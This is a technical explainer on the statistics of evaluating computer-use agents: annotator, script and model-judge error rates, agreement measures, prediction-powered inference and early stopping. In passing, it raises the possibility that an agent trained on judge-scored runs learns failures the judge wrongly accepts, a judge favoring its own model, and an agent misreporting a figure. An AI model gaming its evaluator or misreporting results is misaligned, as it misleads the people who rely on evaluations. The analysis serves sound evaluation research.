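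Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at a typical level of run-to-run variation, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes nine runs per agent. The result would apply only to the tasks tested.

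## How accurate are the verdicts of people, scripts and model judges, and what do errors do to a gain?

Annotators, scripts and model judges all make mistakes, but the sample sizes calculated so far assume that every verdict is correct. Even when the mistakes favor neither agent, they make a real gain look smaller and make it harder to detect.

### How wrong verdicts shrink a gain

There are two kinds of wrong verdict. The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that a judge passes as successes, and the false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it marks as failures. Suppose both rates are 10% and an agent truly succeeds at 40 of 100 tasks. The judge passes 36 of the 40 successes and 6 of the 60 failures, so the measured success rate is 42%. In general:

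measured success rate = false positive rate + true success rate × (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

If the judge has the same error rates for two agents, the first term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

measured gain = true gain × (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

An improved version that truly succeeds at 50% of tasks would also score 50%, because the two kinds of error cancel out. The true gain of 10 points therefore appears as 8.

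The number of tasks needed to detect a gain is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so a gain 0.8 times as large takes about 1.6 times as many tasks. If the two agents attempt different tasks, each agent needs about 605 tasks instead of about 385.

Wrong verdicts weaken a paired comparison more, because they also create false differences between the agents' outcomes. Suppose the true outcomes differ on 25% of tasks and errors on the two agents' runs are independent. The verdicts will then differ on 34% of tasks, and the number of tasks needed to detect the gain rises from about 190 to about 410. The increase is smaller if errors tend to affect both agents on the same tasks, as when a script rejects a valid filename that both chose.

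Researchers who know the error rates can divide the measured gain by 0.8 to estimate the true gain. This increases the standard error by the same factor, so the gain is no easier to detect.

### When the errors differ between agents

Equal error rates can't create a gain on average where none exists, and as long as the two rates add up to less than 100% they can't reverse one either. Unequal rates can do both. In these examples, the judge always has a false negative rate of 10%, but its false positive rate depends on the agent:

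| True success rates (old, new) | False positive rates (old, new) | Measured success rates (old, new) | True gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 50% | 10%, 10% | 42%, 50% | 10 points | 8 points |
| 40%, 40% | 10%, 20% | 42%, 48% | None | 6 points |
| 40%, 48% | 20%, 10% | 48%, 48.4% | 8 points | 0.4 points |
| 40%, 45% | 20%, 10% | 48%, 46% | 5 points | −2 points |

Adding tasks doesn't help in the last three cases. It only makes the study more certain of the wrong answer.

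In the *DigiData* results, the model judge may have hidden a gain. People scored Meta's 1-billion-parameter agent at 35.0% and an agent running on GPT-4o at 27.8%. Sun and colleagues' model judge, also GPT-4o, scored them at 37.7% and 38.0%. It scored the GPT-4o agent 10.2 points higher than people did, the small agent 2.7 points higher and the other four agents 5.5 to 7.0 points higher. The judge may have been lenient toward runs by its own model. But these two agents have the largest and smallest gaps of the six, so chance probably explains part of the difference.

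Training an agent with a model judge could cause a similar problem. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on runs that GPT-5.4 had scored at least 0.75 out of 1. They then used GPT-5.4 to score the trained agent on 160 new tasks, where its average score rose from 0.189 to 0.582. If GPT-5.4 wrongly accepts a certain kind of failure, the training data will include examples of it, and the agent could learn to fail in a way that GPT-5.4 would accept again. The paper doesn't test whether this happened. On 244 OSWorld tasks scored by scripts, the agent improved from 24.6% to 40.2% when it could also use typed commands. This is good evidence that the agent improved, but not of how much it improved on the 160 new tasks.

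Annotators can also favor one agent without meaning to. Suppose one run in ten is borderline, and annotators who hope the new version is better pass 60% of its borderline runs but only 40% of the old version's. This bias alone produces a gain of 2 points, so annotators should not know which agent they are judging. If they judge from screenshots, researchers can remove the agents' names and shuffle the runs. Researchers should also hide the agent's written reasoning where possible, because its style may reveal which agent wrote it. If annotators judge live, researchers can at least use code names.

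Wang and colleagues built annotation software that sorted runs by benchmark and agent and showed the agent's reasoning beside each step. This matters little for testing model judges, which was their purpose, but it would be a weakness in a study comparing two agents.

### How often do people agree?

Nobody has a perfect record of which runs succeeded, so researchers usually check human verdicts by comparing them with one another. Two annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on average for MobileJudgeBench, Wang and colleagues' set of 931 phone trajectories. Lù and colleagues reported 89.3% agreement for the subset of AgentRewardBench's web trajectories that two people judged.

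Percentages like these can look better than they are. If two people each passed 10% of runs completely at random, they would agree 82% of the time, mostly because both would fail most runs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Rosset and colleagues tested their model judge on CUAVerifierBench, a collection of web trajectories judged by humans. On the part judged by hired annotators, pairs working independently agreed on 79.6% of trajectories. Chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement, so kappa was 0.57, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

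| Study | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 88.4% | About 0.77 (estimated from the share of successes) |
| Lù and colleagues | 89.3% | Not given here |
| Rosset and colleagues, independent verdicts | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Rosset and colleagues, after seeing a model's verdict | 82.5% | 0.53 |
| Dong and colleagues, deliberately difficult runs | 85.6% | 0.59 |

In the fourth row, agreement rose but kappa fell. The annotators marked more runs as failures, which raised the agreement expected by chance to about 63%.

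If annotators err independently and are equally likely to misjudge a success and a failure, 88.4% agreement implies that each is wrong about 6% of the time, and 79.6% implies about 11.5%. With a single annotator per run, a true gain of 10 points would appear as about 8.8 points at the lower error rate and 7.7 at the higher one.

Some disagreements arise because the task leaves room for different standards, not because anyone made a mistake. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a task that asks where the NeurIPS 2025 conference takes place. One person might accept an answer that omits the second venue, in Mexico City, and another might reject it. Written criteria for each task can settle such questions before anyone judges a run.

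Agreement also can't reveal mistakes that annotators share. To look for these, an expert on Rosset and colleagues' team rechecked 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the original annotators had marked as successes, and rejected 8 of them. In one of the 8, the agent had to find which item on a page had a desktop screenshot as its picture, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

The expert rejected eight of the 30 accepted runs, or 27%, with a 95% interval of 14% to 44%. The researchers call this a false positive rate, but it is the share of accepted runs that were wrong, not the share of failed runs that were accepted. The expert reviewed only successes, knew that other people had accepted them, and followed stricter guidelines written by a team that was building a strict judge. The result shows that a second expert can reject many accepted runs, but not how many mistakes the original annotators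 made overall.

### Did the annotators correct themselves or defer to the model?

The hired annotators in Rosset and colleagues' study judged each run twice. The first time, they saw the task, a list of criteria and the agent's run. Then they saw the model judge's verdict and reasoning, and said whether they agreed. They changed 34 of their verdicts about the outcome, or 16.6%. Of these changes, 33 matched the model's verdict, 31 from success to failure and two from failure to success. The other change went against the model.

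Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had accepted a run in which the agent found a list of Brooklyn neighborhood maps but never gave it to the user. In another run, the agent listed plausible services for several UPS locations, but the annotator rechecked the screenshots and found none of those services. Anyone with the screenshots can verify such errors, whatever they think of the model.

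Annotators may have made other changes out of deference to the model. Its explanation was detailed, nobody presented the opposite case, and agreeing took less work than looking for a counterargument. The study had no control group that judged the runs again without seeing the model's verdict, so it can't show how many mistakes a second look alone would have caught. It also didn't test whether annotators would accept a deliberately wrong verdict. A practical alternative would be to show a new annotator the cited screenshots without the model's conclusion and ask for an independent verdict.

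This uncertainty affects how accurate the model judge appears, because a judge looks more accurate when people read its reasoning before deciding whether it is right.

### How often do scripts reject real successes?

Scripts are consistent, but they can repeat the same mistake. In the July 2026 audit by Dong and colleagues, 23 of the 150 recorded failures, or 15.3%, were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases the agent had done the task, and in the other seven no agent could have succeeded because the task was broken. Another five cases were unclear.

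| Benchmark | Failures checked | Valid solutions rejected | Broken tasks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

The benchmarks fail in different ways. WebArena compares the agent's answer with a stored one, and this check rejected a correct list of five book recommendations. AssistantBench uses the live web, where one agent looking for a restaurant ran into a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA. An OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. WorkArena checks records in a business database, and the audit found no wrong verdicts there.

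The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. WebArena's interval is about 10% to 42%, and WorkArena's extends up to 14%. The overall figure also depends on who audits the runs. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the two groups of people judged 20.2% and 13.5% of the failure verdicts to be wrong, and the two AI models judged 13.5% and 7.7% to be wrong. The audit's largest limitation is that it included only recorded failures, so it doesn't measure how often scripts accept runs that failed.

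Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, checked the scripts' verdicts on Claude Sonnet 4.5's 361 runs on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. The scripts had passed about 202 runs (55.9%). The researchers reviewed all of these and found no false successes. Two annotators then reviewed the failures and agreed that 34 were really successes, which would raise Claude's success rate to about 65%.

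In one of the 34 runs, Claude changed the Chrome browser's language to Korean with a typed command instead of using the menus. In another, Claude had to name a photo after the mountain in it. The script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg", but not Claude's "Mount Huashan.jpg". A third task was to add a new column to a spreadsheet. The instruction didn't specify where, but the script checked only column C.

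About 21% of the recorded failures were therefore wrong, consistent with the OSWorld figure in Dong and colleagues' audit. The false negative rate is lower, at 14%, because it is the share of the 236 true successes that the scripts rejected. If the scripts had no false positives, a true gain of 10 points would appear as 8.6 points.

This assumes that both agents lose successes at the same rate, which may not be true. Cui and colleagues also tested a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which succeeded at 81 tasks according to the scripts. They don't state how many successes people counted, but their accuracy figures imply between 102 and 111, depending on the judge. The number should be the same for every judge, so the figures aren't fully consistent. Taken at face value, they imply that the scripts missed 21% to 27% of the weaker agent's successes and that Claude's true lead was 35 to 37 points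 instead of 33.5.

A script could also hide part of a gain if the new version of an agent uses typed commands more often than the old one. The new version might complete more tasks, but the script might also reject more of its successes.

On phones, Wang and colleagues found that AndroidWorld's scripts agreed with human verdicts in 94.6% of 205 runs, leaving about 11 disagreements. Most model judges agree with people less often, though the scripts still fall short of the perfect accuracy that people sometimes assume.

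Developers sometimes find script errors when they examine their own agent's failures. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that a Mac benchmark scored some clock tasks as failures although the agent appeared to have completed them correctly. The researchers left those tasks in the published score. This is fairer than correcting only their own agent's results, because a rival's failures may include similar errors that nobody has looked for.

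### How does a model judge reach a verdict?

The simplest model judge receives the task and the final screenshot and judges whether the task was done. It misses anything that happened earlier or isn't visible on the last screen. If the model receives every screenshot instead, a few important details may be hard to find among dozens of images.

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built for web tasks, divides the work into smaller steps. For the task of finding the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buying it on Amazon, it works roughly as follows:

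1. A model writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each. Here the criteria are identifying the product, finding it on Amazon and getting as far as the final purchase step. The model sees only the task at this stage, because earlier versions that also saw the run tended to write criteria that the agent had already met.
2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion. The magazine's page scores highly for the first criterion, and the last Amazon page for the third.
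3. The system picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, up to about five, and a model describes what they show.
4. A model scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions and text alone and then with the screenshots. If the two scores differ, the agent may have claimed something that the screenshots don't support.
5. A model looks for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in the shopping cart.
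6. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The rubric score and the final verdict can differ. An agent that does everything right but then meets a login page it can't pass may get full points on the rubric even though it failed the task. Only the final verdict counts toward the success rate.

Checking claims against screenshots catches errors that people could easily miss. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a standard score by 6.2%, although the figure in the abstract it had opened was 2.8%.

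Screenshots can miss a setting that changed in the background or a file saved in the wrong folder, so the judge that Cui and colleagues built can use the device after the agent has finished. It starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, then looks at earlier screenshots if it needs to. If the result is still unclear, it runs commands or opens apps to check. For example, it can open the list of orders to find out whether an agent bought a book. On Claude's OSWorld runs, the judge's verdicts matched the human ones 92.9% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a judge that read the actions and the last 15 screenshots. However, it needs access to the device as the agent left it, and it could change the evidence while looking for it.

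### How accurate are model judges?

In MobileJudgeBench, Wang and colleagues tested six judging methods with five models each. Accuracy, meaning the share of verdicts that matched human verdicts, ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The best result came from a simple method that gave Gemini 3 Flash up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots and the agent's actions. More elaborate methods didn't consistently do better.

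Accuracy varies even more across other studies. *Are We Done Yet?* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2025) reports at most 73% accuracy on 1,260 tasks in built-in Mac apps. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) later tested five models on Mac, Windows and Linux benchmarks. All five did worse in more complex environments, and even the best ones often disagreed with one another. For web tasks, Lù and colleagues (2025) found that no model judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures according to the experts.

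Accuracy alone doesn't show how much a judge will shrink a gain. That depends on both error rates, which can be calculated from the published results:

| Judge | Human verdicts used for comparison | False positive rate | False negative rate | A 10-point gain appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Sun and colleagues | Phone runs | 10% | 14% | 7.6 points |
| Simple method with Gemini 3 Flash, Wang and colleagues | Phone runs | 15% | 4% | 8.1 points |
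| SPA-Bench method with Qwen2.5-VL, Wang and colleagues | Phone runs | 40% | 2% | 5.8 points |
| AndroidArena method with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Wang and colleagues | Phone runs | 7% | 33% | 6.0 points |
| WebVoyager's judge, Rosset and colleagues | Web runs, in-house experts | 45% | 24% | 3.1 points |
| Universal Verifier, Rosset and colleagues | Web runs, in-house experts | 1% | 32% | 6.7 points |
| Universal Verifier, Rosset and colleagues | Web runs, hired annotators after seeing its verdict | 4% to 8% | 31% to 35% | 6.1 points |
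| Universal Verifier, Rosset and colleagues | Web runs, hired annotators before seeing its verdict | 5% | 62% | 3.3 points |

The third and fourth judges are both about 80% accurate, but they tend to make opposite errors. The Qwen judge accepts 40% of failures, while the Claude judge rejects a third of successes.

Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of the five existing methods misjudged. With GPT-5-mini, most of these errors were successes judged as failures, often because the judge relied on the last screen and missed that the agent had finished earlier. With Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of the 78 errors were failures judged as successes. The agent had typically completed only part of the task or ignored a condition, such as that the parking lot had to be the nearest one.

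The last three rows show how much the Universal Verifier's apparent accuracy depends on the human verdicts used to test it. Rosset and colleagues conclude that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. For the hired annotators, this conclusion is based on a kappa of 0.58, calculated from the verdicts they gave after reading the verifier's reasoning. When they judged without seeing that reasoning, kappa was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators, and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs they had accepted.

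If all the later changes were corrections, the lower error rates are correct. If some were deference, the true rates lie between the lower and higher ones. The in-house experts' verdicts, which gave a kappa of 0.64, don't settle the question, because the designer used the same 140 runs to improve the judge.

The studies also seem to disagree about what makes a judge accurate. Rosset and colleagues ran WebVoyager's judge on GPT-5.2, the same model as their own judge, and it still did much worse than theirs on the in-house runs, with a kappa of 0.43. They conclude that the design matters more than the model. But Wang and colleagues found that a simple design was enough with a good model. The difference may come from the tasks. Only 12 of the 931 phone runs had more than 48 screenshots, so a model could usually see the whole run, while many web tasks end with a written answer with several facts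 to check.

### Why can a ranking be right when the scores are wrong?

If a judge makes errors at the same rates for every agent, the measured success rate rises linearly with the true rate, so a better agent always gets a higher expected score, even when all the scores are far too high. With the Qwen judge from the table, agents with true success rates of 20% and 60% would score about 52% and 75%. The order is correct, but the first score is 32 points too high and the gap has shrunk from 40 points to 23.

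The Qwen judge's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.92, but its scores were wrong by an average of 17.3 points. Sun and colleagues' GPT-4o judge also closely matched the human ranking, but it scored every agent too high.

A high rank correlation is also easier to achieve when the success rates being ranked are far apart. Wang and colleagues ranked 24 combinations of four agents and six benchmarks, with true success rates from 13.7% to 88.6%. Their correlation therefore partly reflects how well the judge identified the easy benchmarks. It is weak evidence that the judge could correctly order two versions of one agent whose success rates differ by 5 points.

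Across the 30 judges, the best predictor of accurate scores was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected. This may be because the formula multiplies the true gain by (2 × balanced accuracy − 1). Precision alone predicted neither accurate scores nor accurate rankings. A strict judge can have high precision while rejecting many real successes.

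### What happened when a stricter judge rescored WebVoyager?

WebVoyager is a benchmark of tasks on live websites with its own model judge. On about 590 tasks, that judge gave Microsoft's small agent Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6% and an agent running on GPT-5 a rate of 90.6%. When Rosset and colleagues rescored the same runs with the Universal Verifier, the rates fell to 37.9% and 71.0%, and the gap between the agents grew from 16 points to 33.

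Assuming the Universal Verifier's verdicts are all correct, WebVoyager's judge accepted 60% of Fara-7B's failures and 72% of GPT-5's, and rejected almost no successes. These errors raised both agents' scores, but they raised Fara-7B's more because it failed more often, which narrowed the gap between them. If the judge had accepted only 60% of GPT-5's failures too, the gap would have narrowed further, to about 12 points.

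A stricter judge doesn't always widen the gap, as the same comparison on two other benchmarks shows:

| Benchmark | Benchmark's own judge (Fara-7B, GPT-5) | Gap | Universal Verifier (Fara-7B, GPT-5) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 74.6%, 90.6% | 16.0 points | 37.9%, 71.0% | 33.1 points |
| Online-Mind2Web | 32.2%, 62.0% | 29.8 points | 15.8%, 48.6% | 32.8 points |
| WebTailBench | 39.6%, 62.5% | 22.9 points | 23.2%, 39.9% | 16.7 points |

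In WebVoyager's own test, its judge agreed with people on 85.3% of 300 tasks, with a kappa of 0.70, about the same as the kappa between human annotators. That test used different agents and an earlier model as the judge. High agreement on one set of runs doesn't guarantee that a judge will be accurate on another.

The Universal Verifier has the same limitation. Its published error rates come only from Fara-7B's runs, not GPT-5's. With the false positive rate of 1% and false negative rate of 32% measured with the in-house experts, GPT-5's score of 71.0% would imply a true success rate of about 104%, which is impossible. The judge must therefore reject a smaller share of GPT-5's successes on WebVoyager than it did of Fara-7B's in that test. This could be because GPT-5's successes are easier to recognize, the tasks are different, or the judge runs on a model closely related to GPT-5.

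The 33-point gap is therefore also uncertain. If the Universal Verifier rejects more of Fara-7B's real successes than of GPT-5's, the true gap is smaller. To find out, people would have to check a sample of both agents' runs without knowing the judge's verdicts or which agent produced each run.

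## How can a fixed annotation budget detect smaller gains?

With a fixed annotation budget, a team can usually detect the smallest gains by having one annotator judge one run per task, on as many tasks as possible. Adding a model judge can make the estimate more precise if people also check a random sample of its verdicts.

### More tasks, more runs or more annotators?

Suppose a team can afford 200 human verdicts on each of two agents. The annotators pass 10% of failures and reject 10% of successes. The team could judge 200 tasks once or 100 tasks twice.

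Errors this large shrink the measured gain to 0.8 times the true gain, so 200 tasks judged once carry about as much information as 0.8² × 200 = 128 perfectly judged tasks. Judging 100 tasks twice can't provide more information than 100 perfectly judged tasks, even if the second annotator catches every mistake.

This calculation applies when the two agents attempt different tasks. In a paired comparison, wrong verdicts also create false disagreements between the agents, which further reduces the statistical power of the 200 tasks. The next table assumes that the agents' true outcomes differ on 25% of tasks (d = 0.25) and that annotators err independently. The second row also assumes that a rerun changes the outcome of 17% of tasks, as it did for the *ComponentBench* agent.

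| Use of 200 verdicts per agent | Equivalent number of perfectly judged tasks | Minimum detectable gain |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one run, one annotator | 94 | 14 points |
| 100 tasks, two runs, one annotator per run | 82 | 15 points |
| 92 tasks, one run, two annotators and a tie-breaker | 74 | 16 points |
| 100 tasks, one run, average of two annotators | 64 | 17 points |

Judging more tasks once is still better than judging fewer tasks twice, but by a smaller margin. If a second annotator caught every mistake, 100 tasks judged twice would be slightly better than 200 judged once. Independent annotators don't achieve that, because when two of them disagree, nobody knows which one is right. A second judgment helps even less when annotators make fewer errors. At a 6% error rate, roughly what the agreement between Wang and colleagues' phone annotators implies, 200 tasks judged once are equivalent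 to 126 judged perfectly, and 100 judged twice are equivalent to 77.

The table counts only the cost of verdicts, but every extra task also needs a run by each agent, and someone has to write the task and prepare the app. At a 10% error rate, adding a second annotator is a better use of the budget than adding tasks once a new run costs more than about 1.8 times as much as a verdict. Under the earlier assumption of five minutes per verdict at $20 an hour, that is about $3 per run. The ten most accurate evaluations of Online-Mind2Web cost between $0.57 and $5.37 per task, so the better choice depends on the agent.

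A team that has run out of tasks but has the budget for more runs would do better to change something between runs. In their DigiWorld apps, D'Oro and colleagues separately varied the task details, stored data, visual theme and starting screen. Performance moved by 9 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model and on which of these changed. A rerun with different data therefore tests something that an identical rerun would miss, though it still covers the same kind of task.

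Wrong verdicts also bias the measured success rates, and adding more tasks does not remove this bias. To correct it, researchers need to know how often the verdicts are wrong.

### Combining a few human verdicts with many model verdicts

Prediction-powered inference is a way to use a model judge without trusting it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific data in general, such as predicted protein structures. Applied to agents, people judge a random sample of n trajectories. The model judges the same n and also N others that no person looks at. The human verdicts show how far off the model is on average, and that amount is used as a correction:

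corrected success rate = model's average on the N + average of (human verdict − model verdict) on the n

Suppose the model passes 480 of 1,000 trajectories, or 48%. On another 100, the model passes 49 and human annotators pass 43, so the model overestimates the success rate by 6 percentage points. Subtracting this from 48% gives a corrected success rate of 42%.

The uncertainty has two parts, one from each set of trajectories:

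variance = variance of (human verdict − model verdict) / n + variance of model verdicts / N

If the model is wrong 10% of the time and about half the trajectories succeed, the variance is 0.1/100 + 0.25/1,000 = 0.00125, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points. The 100 human verdicts alone would give 5 points. Reaching 3.5 without the model would take 200 human verdicts, so the model in effect doubles the human sample. Most of the remaining variance comes from the first term, so judging more trajectories by model soon adds little. Even with unlimited model verdicts, the estimate would be only as precise as one from 250 human verdicts alone.

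The correction can go wrong if the model is poor, because subtracting a noisy judge's verdicts adds noise. A later version therefore gives the model an adjustable weight, λ:

tuned success rate = human average on the n + λ × (model's average on the N − model's average on the n)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the model's verdicts. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), a suitable weight λ guarantees a variance no larger than with human verdicts alone. But researchers have to estimate λ from the same few human verdicts, so the guarantee is less reliable in small samples.

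Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, worked out how many human verdicts the tuned method saves. The result depends on ρ, the correlation between human and model verdicts:

equivalent human verdicts = n / ( 1 − ρ² × N / (n + N) )

For the 90%-accurate judge, ρ² is 0.64, and the 100 human verdicts are worth about 239. Among real judges, ρ² varies widely. If half the runs succeed, the error rates of Sun and colleagues' GPT-4o judge imply a ρ² of about 0.58, which would make 100 human verdicts worth about 210. The Universal Verifier's agreement with hired annotators who had not yet seen its reasoning implies a ρ² of only about 0.16, which would make 100 verdicts worth about 117.

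Based on simulations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the method when ρ² is at least 0.4. Below 0.2, Arawjo recommends improving the judge or using the human verdicts alone. Each agent should have at least 30 human verdicts, with 15 as the absolute minimum. Perfect agreement between the judge and so few human verdicts is misleading, because the formula then treats the judge as infallible. To correct for this, Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases per agent, one false success and one false failure, and disclosing them.

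The human sample must be random. If annotators pick the trajectories that are quickest to label, the team will measure the judge's errors on easy cases and apply the correction to hard ones. The team also can't use the annotators' verdicts to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then look more accurate on those trajectories than on the rest.

Even a judge that agrees well with people can make a comparison misleading if its verdicts are used directly, because agreement measures how often the judge is wrong, and its errors may still favor one side. In one of Arawjo's simulations with a biased judge, Cohen's kappa was 0.81, higher than any human agreement reported earlier, but tests on the judge's raw verdicts still found a difference that did not exist about 37% of the time.

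### Using it to compare two agents

For a paired comparison, the team applies the same method to differences. For every task, it subtracts the model's verdict on the old agent's run from its verdict on the new agent's run. It does the same with human verdicts on the chosen tasks, so people have to judge both agents' runs on each of those. The team then corrects the model's average difference over all the tasks by the average error in its differences on the tasks that people judged.

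The savings are smaller than for a single success rate because a difference contains two model verdicts, and either can be wrong. With d = 0.25, a model that is wrong 10% of the time, 100 tasks judged by people and 1,000 others judged by the model, the standard errors are:

| Method | Standard error of the gain | Equivalent number of human-judged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 5.0 points | 100 |
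| Original prediction-powered inference | 4.7 points | 112 |
| Tuned version | 3.8 points | 175 |

The tuned version lowers the minimum detectable gain from about 13 points to about 10, but its 1,000 extra tasks require 2,000 more agent runs. Even at 57 cents each, new runs would cost at least $1,140, before paying for the model judge. Having people judge 75 more tasks instead would require 150 trajectories, or about $500 at the earlier price of $3.33 for two verdicts per trajectory. The method makes sense when the runs already exist, or when tasks are so long that a verdict costs far more than a run.

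A model judge also can't make up for a shortage of tasks. If a benchmark has 135 tasks, as in Bishop and colleagues' study, and people judge a random 50 while a 90%-accurate model judges the other 85, the result is about as precise as 84 human verdicts. A perfect model would raise that to 135, the maximum. Running the same tasks ten times would produce 1,350 trajectories for the model to judge, but they would still provide little information about how the agent would do on other tasks.

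### Do error rates carry over from one agent to another?

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows why measuring a judge's error rates once and using them to correct every later agent's score, though cheaper, can fail. A judge's accuracy depends on the trajectories it reads, and these differ between agents. The paper cites, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench in which three judges recognized 84% to 88% of the real successes among the shortest third of trajectories, but 18% to 48% among the longest third. If an agent takes long routes, the judges would miss far more of its successes than their average error rate suggests.

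The researchers tested the two approaches on a partly simulated benchmark with four agents. Correcting every score with error rates from a shared set of trajectories left one agent's score off by 24.5 points and never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. When people instead judged a random sample of each agent's own runs, the average error stayed below 0.3 points. In a separate simulation, judging 12% of the runs was enough to reduce the typical error to about 2 points.

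A close relative of prediction-powered inference lets annotators check some kinds of trajectory more often than others, as long as every trajectory has a known chance of selection. It weights each human verdict by the inverse of that chance. In simulations, spending more of the budget on doubtful cases reduced the variance by only about 0.1% with 20,000 runs and about 5.5% with 500,000, compared with a plain random sample. A plain random sample is much easier to carry out correctly, so it is the better default.

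These results come from simulations in which the true outcomes are known and the human verdicts are always right. The researchers have not yet tried the method with live model judges and real agents. The main argument for random checking is mathematical and holds for any judge.

### Can people review only the runs that the model rejects?

Sun and colleagues divided the work differently when cleaning the 152,000 human demonstrations in their training data. A model judge, tuned to accept few failures, checked every demonstration. Those it accepted went into the dataset without human review. People reviewed the ones it rejected and kept any that had succeeded. This process removed 5.3% of the demonstrations.

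This works well for training data because nearly all the demonstrations were already good. If the judge passed 8% of failures, as one of their judges did in testing, only about one in 200 of the remaining demonstrations would be bad. The human review prevented good demonstrations from being rejected, which would have wasted expensive work.

In an evaluation, the same procedure makes the score worse. Suppose an agent succeeds at 400 of 1,000 tasks, and the judge has the error rates of the GPT-4o judge, which passes 10% of failures and rejects 14% of successes:

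| | Runs counted as successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 400 | 40% |
| Model judge alone | 344 real + 60 false = 404 | 40.4% |
| After people review all 596 rejected runs | 400 real + 60 false = 460 | 46% |

The judge's false positives and false negatives had nearly canceled out. Reviewers corrected only the false negatives, so their 596 reviews moved the score from almost exactly right to 6 points too high. The remaining bias equals the false positive rate times the share of runs that fail, so it is largest for weak agents. It could be much larger for web agents, since at least 30% of the runs that each model judge accepted in Lù and colleagues' study were failures.

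Reviewing a random sample of the accepted runs corrects for false successes. If people checked 100 of the 404 accepted runs in the example, they would expect to find about 15 false successes and could reduce the total accordingly. That estimate would add a standard error of only about 1.4 points. Reviewing only rejected runs is defensible when evidence shows that the judge almost never accepts a failure, as Cui and colleagues found for OSWorld's scripts after checking every success.

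In a paired comparison, a team could have people review only the tasks on which the model's verdicts for the two agents differ, but the benefit depends entirely on the model making the same errors for both agents, which the team can't assume. With d = 0.25 and 10% errors, the model would flag about 100 of 294 tasks. It would miss 18% of the real differences, so a 10-point gain would appear as 8.2, but under that assumption the study would be about as precise as one with 241 perfectly judged tasks. Having people also check a random 50 of the unflagged tasks would remove the need for the assumption, but also most of the benefit. The study would then be about as precise as one in which people judged a random 150 of the 294 tasks and the model judged the rest.

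### Can a study stop early?

Another way to save money is to stop as soon as the result is clear. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) tested this on completed benchmark runs covering software repair, operating apps through code, and using tools while talking to a customer. For each pair of agents, Huang revealed the recorded results in hundreds of random orders and checked whether the early results already supported the same conclusion as the full set.

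The tasks, agents and outcomes were all fixed, and only the order changed. A partial run could declare a winner, declare that there was no lead, or leave the comparison unresolved. Huang counted a share of the tasks as enough if it met all of these targets:

- No more than 5% of the conclusions in either direction contradicted the full benchmark.
- No more than 5% of comparisons reached a conclusion before the run had covered every group of tasks, such as every software repository, roughly in proportion.
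- No more than 25% of comparisons remained unresolved.

The share needed depends on the benchmark and on how large a lead the user cares about:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Any lead | Lead of more than 5 points | Lead of more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | About 500 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | More than 95% | 55% | 35% |

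AppWorld needed only about 88 tasks, while SWE-bench Verified needed about 450. The obstacle was usually unresolved comparisons rather than wrong conclusions. After a quarter of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, the rule made few mistakes, but only because it had left 94% of comparisons unresolved. On SWE-bench Lite, 27% were still unresolved after 95% of the tasks.

Part of the difficulty comes from Huang's strict requirement that every repository be represented in proportion. When Huang relaxed this requirement by one task per repository, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough. The difficulty also comes from counting every lead, however small. When one agent leads another by a single task, their order on the full benchmark is close to random, and reproducing it takes nearly all the tasks. A developer who wants to know which agent is better has no reason to reproduce that order.

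For the same reason, the 15% for AppWorld means only that 88 tasks were enough to predict the result on 585 particular tasks, not that 88 are enough to establish which agent is better in general. None of these benchmarks involves operating a screen, so a test of phone agents could need a smaller or larger share of its tasks.

Task order also matters. On tau-bench, Huang ran the cheapest tasks first. The first quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5% of the full price, but it never covered all the subject areas in proportion. In four of the five cases where one agent led by more than 5 points, the partial results showed no lead of that size. A team that may stop early should therefore run its tasks in random order.

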